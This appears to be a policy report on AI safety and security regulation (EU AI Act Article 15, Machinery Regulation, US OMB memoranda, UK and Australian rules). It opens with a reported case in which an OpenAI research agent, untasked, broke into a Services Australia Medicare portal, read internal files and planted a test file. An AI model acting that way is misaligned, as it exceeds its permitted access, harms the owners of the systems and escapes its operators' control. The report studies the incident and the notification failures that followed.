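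OpenAI gave an AI agent a research task about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into another's portal for Medicare statistics. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords.

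The incident happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, while reviewing old training and test runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tip-offs from the public.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 55 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
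| From the email to someone at Services Australia seeing it | About 36 hours |
| From then until the portal went offline | About 4 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of it | 9 days |

The breach was a control incident for OpenAI, since neither the company nor an attacker had told the agent to break in, and a cybersecurity incident for Services Australia. No approval procedure for the agency's own AI would have prevented it, and no contract with an AI supplier would have obliged anyone to report it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

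Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anybody. Some early warnings will turn out to be wrong and waste the recipients' time. But while OpenAI investigated, the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same flaw, and Services Australia could have checked its own logs. Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, and that this let it tell New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

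The case also bears on the objection in Parnes (2026), *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". This is too harsh if it means that the agencies forgot about victims, because under the eighth practice operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. But the practices are mostly for the agent's operator, with little guidance for an agency in the position of Services Australia on how to respond to such a notice. Because the practices are voluntary, the agency also cannot insist on getting one.

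Services Australia could also have handled the incident better. Nobody saw the email on the day it arrived, and staff rated the incident "low" in impact. That rating fit the data involved but not the incident's wider importance, and it may have delayed telling ministers. ANAO, the national audit office, had already found the agency's handling of cyber incidents only partly effective. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Secrecy makes sense while a flaw is open to attack, but by then the portal had been offline for three days.

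The government ordered a rapid review. The prime minister's department (PM&C) issued the *Terms of Reference* on 24 September, asking whether existing arrangements for reporting and sharing information were adequate. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but released neither the findings nor the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check what the reviewers concluded about the delays. One recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. This creates no duty yet, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes.

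According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This would give them a reason to come forward, particularly when the victim might otherwise never notice, as with the Medicare portal. Without waiting for the law, public bodies can publish a contact address for such warnings, have someone read it at night and at weekends, and decide beforehand who needs to hear about a breach by an AI agent, even when the stolen data seems harmless.

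## Which requirements are binding

Nobody can penalise an operator of AI agents for ignoring the incident practices of October 2026, and many other government documents on AI security and safety are equally unenforceable. To find out what a public body must do, it helps to ask who can enforce a rule and what happens if it is breached.

Suppose the benefits assistant reveals the secret address of the woman who fled a violent partner. What happens next depends on the kind of rule that somebody broke:

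- Advice. Nobody can penalise the office, although a court may treat well-known advice as evidence of what a careful office would have done.
- Internal government policy. A central ministry can order the office to switch the assistant off, but the woman usually cannot sue over the breach.
- Contract terms. The office can withhold payment from its supplier or claim damages. The woman is not a party to the contract, so she normally gets nothing.
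- Law. A regulator can issue orders or fines, and she may be able to claim compensation.

The ETSI standard on AI security is voluntary until a council writes it into a contract, after which the supplier has to follow it.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most far-reaching law on the subject. It entered into force in August 2024, applies in stages and places most of its duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Its *Article 15*, available from the European Commission, requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers, the companies or public bodies that develop a system or have it developed, must state its accuracy in the instructions for use.

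For robustness, the Article requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interactions with people and other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this, but they are not mandatory. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs.

On cybersecurity, a system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Article does not name prompt injection, but hiding an instruction in a claimant's letter is plainly an attempt to alter the system's outputs.

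The Article gives no figures. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* contrasts the Act's qualitative approach, which puts systems into categories, with the calculations that IEC 61508 requires. An inspector can check whether a trip fails on fewer than 0.2% of demands, but has no such limit to check for an "appropriate" level of robustness. The Act directs the Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

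The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. A benefits office can therefore meet it partly through ordinary software that limits which files its AI assistant can open, even though nobody can make the language model immune to attack.

A provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies are liable to fines, so a council may be fined in one country but not in another for the same failure.

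### What counts as a safety component

An AI system can be high-risk under Annex I or Annex III of the Act. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists particular uses, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

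*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition of a safety component in July. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

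The second half of the definition prevents suppliers from avoiding the rules by describing their product as an efficiency tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though saving gas is not a safety function.

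### The three examples under the Act

The dosing model is probably high-risk, although its supplier could argue that its purpose is to save chlorine and that the independent trip prevents any poisoning. The European Commission explains endangerment as an increase in hazard, and in the earlier calculation the model raised dangerous doses from one every twenty years to one every two years. The closest case in *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission page of examples, is a system that adjusts traffic lights, which the Commission counts as a safety component.

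Recital 55 of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points the other way. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Our waterworks can run on its conventional controller, so the model fits that description. A waterworks that could no longer dose without its model might claim that the model was now necessary and therefore not a safety component. That reading would perversely reward the more dependent waterworks, so a court would probably look for another.

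The Commission's examples do not settle every case, and a supplier with a borderline product can find examples for both including and excluding it. The examples include real-time translation between transport staff and drivers but exclude a tool that predicts when traffic infrastructure needs maintenance. Yet McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists detecting maintenance needs among the safety functions in the same draft guidelines, if neglecting those needs may directly compromise the infrastructure. Software that looks for anomalies in an electricity grid is included in one example and excluded in another, apparently depending on whether it supports critical decisions or merely adds to what the operator knows.

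The ambulance-ranking model is an easier case because Annex III separately lists the classification of emergency calls and the prioritisation of emergency response, so there is no need to decide whether the model is a safety component. The dispatcher's presence does not matter either because, according to the European Commission, human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a provider intends a system.

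Annex III also covers AI that evaluates whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not outputs that materially influence how an office examines an individual case. The benefits assistant only summarises letters and drafts replies, but a caseworker who relies on a summary is likely to be influenced by it. The office could claim the exemption more safely for a tool that only sends letters to the right team. Splitting the assistant into several agents would not make it exempt, because the Commission's draft treats agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

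An office that turns a general product into a high-risk system can become the system's provider and have to prove that it complies. Under the European Union's revised rules, the original supplier must then hand over the necessary documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing. This would fill some of the gaps in the evidence that offices now get from suppliers. But the supplier is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, so an office should read the terms before it starts to build.

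### Components used solely for cybersecurity

Recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity, such as an AI system that watches the waterworks' network for intruders, should not qualify as safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission accordingly excludes a system that monitors the networks of an electricity grid, alerts security staff and works independently of the equipment that controls the grid.

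The answer can differ if a manufacturer builds the same detector into a regulated product such as a lift. The European Commission says in its draft that cybersecurity components in such products can count as safety components if their failure could endanger people, and that the exclusion in recital 55 covers only critical infrastructure.

The hardest case is a detector at the waterworks that blocks suspicious commands automatically. If it mistook an operator's order to stop the pump for an attack, it could prolong an overdose. The recital excludes this detector because its purpose is still solely cybersecurity, but the detector meets the definition in the Act's articles because its failure would endanger health. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles. The better view is therefore that a detector is high-risk if it can block safety-relevant commands,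 but not if it only raises an alert.

The exclusion has a sensible reason. Security teams need to update their tools within hours when attackers change methods, and a plant could be left exposed during a new conformity assessment. The works can avoid the dispute by wiring the stop button so that no network software can block it.

### Dates and missing standards

The Omnibus postponed these duties. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, which would include all three of our examples. For systems that are high-risk under Annex I, it applies from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

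Providers and deployers of existing systems intended for public authorities have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030. Other existing systems are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. A private water company that installed a dosing model in 2027 would therefore have a legal reason not to improve it. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a supplier that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards.

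The European Union cites the late preparation of standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. Without such a standard, the provider has to work out what "appropriate" robustness means and can't be sure that the regulator will agree. The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once supporting standards were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. Under the final law, the duties start on the fixed dates even if standards are late again.

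The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements, has its own security requirements. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and meets them also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers that part. The provider must still show accuracy and robustness separately.

### Machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals more specifically with physical safety. It requires an outside body, rather than the manufacturer alone, to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The Regulation also links security to safety by requiring that connecting another device to a machine not create a hazardous situation.

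It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned from data before sale but no longer changes. If the term excludes such models, the manufacturer of a warehouse robot might be able to avoid outside assessment by freezing the model that detects people. That would be a poor result, because freezing a model stops it from changing after sale but does not show that it recognises a person in a raincoat. The model might also avoid the high-risk label, which depends on a requirement for outside assessment.

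Since the Omnibus, Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that this regulation has become the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Until machinery has its own standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, provided they are ready in time.

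### American policy and contracts

The main AI rules for US federal agencies are internal policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies on the president's behalf, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

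Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to such systems. They have to test a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They also have to provide human oversight, a way to appeal and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Where practicable, the system must have a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system for that purpose.

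An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The first ground makes sense, for example if switching off a flood-warning model for tests would leave a town without warnings. The second is easier to abuse, because an agency that has come to depend on an untested system can say that testing it would disrupt critical work. Agencies must report waivers to OMB.

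The "principal basis" test seems harder to meet than the EU's "materially influence" test. If the assistant's summary shapes a caseworker's view without deciding the case, the assistant could be high-risk under EU law but not high-impact under the US memorandum. The memorandum also does not bind the local utilities and ambulance services that run most of the systems in which an error could injure someone.

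Contracts can extend the policy to suppliers. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, tells agencies to bar suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without explicit consent, and to make sure they can monitor the AI they buy. An executive order of July 2025 adds terms on the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of language models. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke those terms and failed to fix the breach, the supplier pays for removing the model. A benefits office could use a similar clause for security, making the supplier pay if it changed the model without notice and the untested version leaked case files.

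### British law and Australian policy

British rules written for AI in government are mostly guidance, such as the voluntary Code on AI cyber security and the government's 2025 *AI Playbook*. But older laws that don't mention AI bind all three of our examples.

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect the public from risks created by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Courts take this to mean that a precaution is required unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a £5,000 sensor would remove a realistic chance of poisoning a town, the waterworks must buy it. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An inspector can order a dangerous activity to stop before anyone is hurt.

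The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require large water suppliers and many health bodies to manage the security risks to their systems, and set fines of up to £17 million. Data protection law requires the benefits office to secure its case files. Enforcement is weakest against central government, because the safety regulator can prosecute a private waterworks but can only publicly censure a Crown body, such as a ministry, for the same failure.

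These laws apply to any technology, so they cover AI even without AI standards. But to judge whether the waterworks has done everything reasonably practicable, an inspector needs to know what counts as good practice for a dosing model. The guidance can supply part of the answer and may gain practical force that way.

Australia relies on an internal policy that is mandatory for most federal agencies. Version 2.0 of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* took effect in December 2025. Agencies must name accountable officials, publish statements about their use of AI, and register the more significant uses and assess their impact. The policy imposes no fines and does not cover state-run ambulance or water services.

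| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Subject | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | EU | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Law | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | EU | Safety of machines and their components | Law | January 2027; AI additions by August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | EU | Security of products with digital elements | Law | Main duties from December 2027 |
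| M-25-21 | US | Federal agencies' use of AI | Internal policy | April 2025; minimum practices by April 2026 |
| M-25-22 | US | Federal purchases of AI | Internal policy, carried out through contract terms | April 2025 |
| Incident practices | US | AI agents that break their limits | Advice | October 2026 |
| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act | Great Britain | Risks from any work | Law | 1974 |
| Network and Information Systems Regulations | UK | Security of essential services | Law | 2018 |
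| Code on AI cyber security | UK | Security of AI | Advice | 2025 |
| Policy for AI in government | Australia | Federal agencies' use of AI | Internal policy | Version 2.0, December 2025 |

### Whether more of this should be law

Supporters of mandatory rules argue that managers otherwise have too little incentive to invest in safety. A water utility manager who buys a second chlorine sensor has to pay for it this year, but the poisoning it prevents would probably not have happened during her career anyway. Her customers can't put pressure on her by leaving, so supporters think the law should require the sensor if her budget gives her no reason to buy it.

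American water systems provide the best evidence. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states, supported by industry associations, challenged this in court, and the EPA withdrew the requirement in October. An inspector running a simple scan could have found the exposed controllers that attackers used to get into Minnesota's water systems in July 2026, but nobody can show that inspections would have reached those utilities in time.

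However, passing a law does not ensure that utilities comply. A 2018 US law requires all but the smallest water systems to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to write emergency plans. In May 2024 the EPA reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were in breach. This weakens the case for new duties that nobody will check, but also shows that leaving utilities to organise themselves had not worked.

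Opponents argue first that the standards are not ready. The EU's postponement supports them, and the EU concedes that compliance was more burdensome than expected. In 2022, *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* predicted that standards bodies would harmonise or replace IEC 61508 by 2024, yet engineers still use the 2010 edition. A duty that nobody knows how to meet favours large suppliers with many lawyers and does little to protect an ambulance service.

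They also argue that mandatory rules delay benefits. The same paper says conservative safety standards are holding back AI that could cut emissions from coal-fired power stations. It probably overstates the obstacle, since the entry on AI in IEC 61508 covers only fault correction. Waymo's record is better evidence, because if its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, each year of delay leads to injuries they would have prevented. But mandatory approval only slowed Waymo, which built that record in places such as California, where a driverless taxi service needs state permits.

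The third objection is that organisations will comply on paper without becoming more secure, just as the Nimrod safety case was treated as a form-filling exercise. A law can even reduce security, as the EU's exemption for unchanged systems could if suppliers hold back improvements to keep it.

These objections are strong against a legal duty to prove that a model is accurate or resists attack when nobody has agreed how to measure either, but much weaker against duties that an inspector can already check. For example, an inspector can check whether a waterworks keeps its controllers unreachable from the internet and sets a fixed limit on the chlorine dose. A government could require both safeguards now, with money for inspectors and for small utilities that cannot afford the work, and keep the other requirements as advice until there are standards to enforce.
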